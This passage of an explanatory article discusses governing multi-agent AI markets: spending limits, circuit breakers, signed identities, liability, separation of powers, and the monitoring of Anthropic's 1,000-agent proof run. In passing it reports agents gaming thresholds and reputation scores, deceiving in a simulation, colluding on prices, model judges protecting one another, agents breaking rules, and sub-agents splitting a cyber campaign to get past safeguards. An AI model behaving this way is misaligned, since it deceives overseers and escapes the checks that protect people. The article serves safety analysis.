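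A tiny fee on every interaction could also discourage agents from flooding a system. At a tenth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost $2,400, while an agent making 200 requests would have paid 20 cents. However, useful messages, including warnings, would also cost money.

Spending limits are simpler. If an agent can spend $100 a minute and a person needs 30 minutes to respond, the agent can spend at most $3,000 in that time, however clever it is. But 10,000 agents that each obey this limit could spend $30 million together, so a market needs limits on groups as well as on individual agents.

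Tomašev and colleagues also want automatic "circuit breakers" that respond when trading suddenly speeds up or one group takes an unusual share of computing power. The mildest response would slow down a few agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity until someone had identified the cause. Agents would probably learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so the researchers recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret. But then honest companies couldn't know in advance what might halt their business.

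### Identity, liability and arbitration

When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems that would trace actions to agents and whoever they act for, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm. For example, an agent's ID could link to its owner and safety certificates. A rollback system could undo some of the agent's actions, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment.

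Companies have already built some of these safeguards. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so websites can check that the requests came from it. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere.

A signature only helps if services check it and refuse unsigned requests. Many agents exist for only a few minutes, and may create others before they stop. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent's identity to trace back to a legal owner, even if another agent created it. An identity can show who is accountable for an action, but not whether the action was safe.

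Attribution matters for liability because it affects whether a company saves money by taking precautions. Suppose a company can spend $100 on a check that prevents a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage to others. If the company always had to pay for the damage, skipping the check would cost it $500 on average, so it would buy the check. If investigators could trace only 10% of such damage to the company, that expected cost would fall to $50 and the company would skip the check. The same would happen if investigators always succeeded but the company had only $5,000. Compulsory insurance would solve the second problem, and insurers could charge more for agents with poor safeguards or refuse to cover them.

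Liability is harder to assign when a group causes the harm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law already treats a firm as one legal entity, so the firm is liable rather than its individual employees. That approach works well for a team of agents with one operator. It works less well for the two companies' agents that overloaded a public database, because each agent did what its own principal wanted and no organisation connected them.

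Agents might resolve some disputes without a judge. In an example from *Virtual Agent Economies*, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in exchange for some of the currency that agents use among themselves, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Some safe Pareto improvements use similar side payments. But Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, so the currency might gradually flow to the users with the best agents.

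Other disputes would need an arbitrator, and people couldn't hear them all. If 1% of a million daily contracts led to disputes, and each dispute took 15 minutes to resolve, more than 300 people would have to work on them full time. AI judges could handle the small cases and leave appeals to people. Since models tend to favour answers from models like themselves, the market could exclude any judge that runs on the same model as one of the parties.

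### Separating powers among agents

An agent that plans a task, carries it out and evaluates the result can overlook or hide its own mistakes. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes dividing these powers among three independent branches. The first sets the rules for each task in contracts that nobody can alter later. The second does the work within those rules, on secure hardware. The third checks the work before anyone receives it or takes an irreversible step, and refers difficult cases to a court-like body. In the bakery example, the forecaster couldn't lower the standard for its own forecast.

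*AgentCity* (2026) divides the powers differently. Agents write the operating rules, software carries them out, and people settle disputes. People also design the overall structure, so the agents can't vote to remove people's power to settle disputes. The paper describes an experiment, with methods fixed in advance, to test whether agents in an economy with shared resources develop a division of labour and govern themselves.

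Ruan argues that agents will learn to game reputation scores unless institutions enforce the rules. The paper cites a 2025 simulation called La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, although nothing explicitly rewarded deception. The deceptive agents accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest ones. This supports the claim that unchecked cheating can be profitable, but doesn't show that Ruan's proposed three branches would stop it. Ruan describes a design for an international payments system as an example, but reports no test of it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which has an interest in the proposal because it would run on the NetX platform and use its token.

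The branches also have to be independent in practice. If all three run on the same model, they may miss the same problems or protect one another, as some Claude judges did when they protected another Claude model's refusals. Using models from different developers should help, although their errors are correlated too.

Ruan acknowledges that the design also doesn't solve the problem of detecting and controlling general intelligence that forms across a network, as the patchwork AGI hypothesis predicts. The branches check whether each task follows its contract, so every task could pass even as the agents together became capable of far more than anyone had approved.

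Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring for this directly, by mapping which agents work together and watching for stable, tightly connected clusters and sudden jumps in the difficulty of the problems a group can solve. But a tight cluster might be a busy payment service, and agents that copy or replace themselves would be hard to track. If the agents worked across several companies' systems, each company would see only part of the network.

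### A thousand agents and one theorem

The best-documented safeguards for a large group come from a much simpler setting, in which one company ran all the agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents produce a new computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Unlike in September, the agents had no platform designed for mathematics and no researcher to direct them.

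Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It gave them the theorem and 59 intermediate steps to prove, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the usual approach, and 47 results from the September proof. The lead divided up the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. They submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them. During the run, software sent the lead 19 messages that gave the time left and encouraged it to keep going.

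| | September project | November experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Human direction | One researcher | None |

The comparison doesn't show how much the larger team helped, because the November agents also ran on a newer model and started with results from the earlier proof.

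Anthropic used three main controls. Each agent worked on its own virtual computer without internet access, and could reach the database, the repository and the model only through a gateway. This limited what a harmful action could affect. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran and could block harmful ones. A separate monitor reviewed all the team's actions, but did not have to do so in real time.

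Zhang and colleagues report mostly practical problems from earlier attempts. When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because they used up the memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual computer solved this and isolated the agents from one another. In early attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped working together effectively.

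The official database may itself have been a safeguard. It gave Anthropic's agents a legitimate way to share work, and their supervisors knew where to look, whereas OpenAI's July agents improvised a message board. But a thousand agents can still organise through an official channel, so the monitors have to understand what the agents write there.

Time, tokens and proof length measure how well the team worked but not how well the controls worked. Testers could measure the controls by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitors catch. The project was also an easy case for safety because the agents all had the same principal, a computer could check their answers, and they knew the theorem was provable. By contrast, many of the July agents broke rules while stuck on tasks they couldn't complete.

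### Training and testing agents together

To improve cooperation, developers could also train agents in groups and reward them for what they achieve together. Anthropic reports that its agents cooperate well when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble working with long-lived agents that have their own goals and no clear rank.

However, agents can use the same skills to collude. Agents that communicate clearly, keep promises and trust their partners can share a server fairly, but they can also work together to keep prices high. Training in collaboration may also have helped OpenAI's July agents organise themselves.

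Group training would therefore have to teach agents when to cooperate. It could combine tasks in which agents should share a resource, compete on price, or report another agent. Tests would have to cover the same range. Suppose training raises the rate of cooperation from 60% to 95% on a shared server, and from 30% to 80% among sellers who could fix prices. A test with only the server would show a big improvement, even though the agents had become worse at telling the two situations apart.

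More capable agents should be better at working out who would be harmed, but only if they can see enough of the situation. A result from a simulated market would be more convincing if the agents behaved the same way in a real market with small sums at stake, because agents may recognise a simulation.

Testing every combination of agents is impossible. Twenty models can form 190 pairs and 15,504 different groups of five, even without varying the instructions or the number of copies. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing groups continuously, including with AI systems that try to make them fail, and halting the market if a serious weakness appears. Anderson describes a real case in which hackers got past safeguards by dividing a cyber campaign among sub-agents. Testers therefore have to judge what the whole group achieves, as well as whether each agent's part looks harmless.

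### Which safeguards hold up as agents improve

A safeguard may stop working if it relies on agents being less skilled than the people who designed it, on someone reporting honestly, or on every developer taking part. The table gives a rough assessment of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | In use for agents? | Needs less skilled agents? | Needs honest reports? | Needs every developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
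| Isolation behind a gateway | Yes, within companies | Yes, or they may find flaws the designers missed | No | No |
| Checks on each action | Yes, within companies | Partly, since the checker must recognise harm | Yes, from the checker | No |
| Speed and spending limits | Yes, for single accounts | Very little | No, if the operator keeps the meter | Only for limits across companies |
| Signed identities | In part | Very little | Yes, about ownership | Nearly all |
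| Stakes and reputation | Mostly proposed | Yes, or cheating goes unnoticed | Yes | Everyone in the market |
| Fees for harm | Mostly proposed | Very little, if the harm is measurable | Yes, about the damage | Everyone who shares the resource |
| Separation of powers | Mostly proposed | Partly, since the judges must understand the work | Yes, from the judges | Everyone in the market |
| Monitoring for network intelligence | Proposed | Yes, or a group may conceal its abilities | Yes | Nearly all |

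Limits on spending hold up best because people can enforce them without understanding what an agent is planning. They still depend on ordinary security, since an agent that took over the payment system could raise its own limit. Safeguards that require someone to judge an agent's work are more fragile. Developers can use more capable judges as agents improve, but then they have to trust the judges.

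Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single very capable system, because outsiders can observe the agents' dealings with each other but not a single model's reasoning. This is an advantage when agents have to trade through a common market, but a smaller one when they collude tacitly, because an overseer may see only matching prices.

Some people who run many agents doubt that containment will last. Yegge (2026), in *Fences, not Sandboxes*, describes using 50 to 60 agents to build a video game and predicts that laws, rather than containment programs, will govern AI systems. Yegge lets only agents running on Claude Fable, the most capable model in the group, talk to people. But Yegge is the only principal and can shut all the agents down. Laws for agents with many owners would need an enforcer with similar power, so they would probably supplement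 technical limits, not replace them.

### Competition from outside the market

A well-designed market protects people only if agents trade in it. Safety checks cost money and take time, so safer agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, but buyers will usually pay only for benefits they receive themselves.

Suppose safety checks add $10 to the price of the bakery's $200 forecast. They save the bakery an average of $4 in losses from bad forecasts and prevent an average of $20 of harm to other people. The checks are worth $24 in total, but because the bakery gets only $4 of that, it can save $6 by hiring an unchecked agent outside the market. Ruan proposes building safety into the whole system so that careful agents don't bear the cost alone. Careful agents would then no longer be at a disadvantage within the market,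 but the bakery could still hire outside it.

No company or government can close the boundary alone. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes the boundary's permeability as the result of many people's choices, and changing it as a collective action problem. If one country required its agents to use a supervised market, some business would move to countries that didn't. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for international agreements so that no country becomes a haven for unsafe agents, though such agreements would be slow to negotiate and hard to verify.

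Organisations that agents depend on, such as cloud providers, banks and payment companies, could act sooner by refusing to serve agents that have no verified owner or insurance. The bakery would then gain little by leaving the market, because an unchecked forecaster would struggle to rent computers or get paid.

These safeguards would give a few organisations a lot of power over everyone else's agents. A company that controlled the identity registry could shut out its rivals, and a government could use it to silence critics. A group of agents that captured the registry could give itself new identities or disable the circuit breakers. Splitting control among several independent bodies would make capture harder, but if all of them had to agree, stopping a fast-moving group of agents would take longer.
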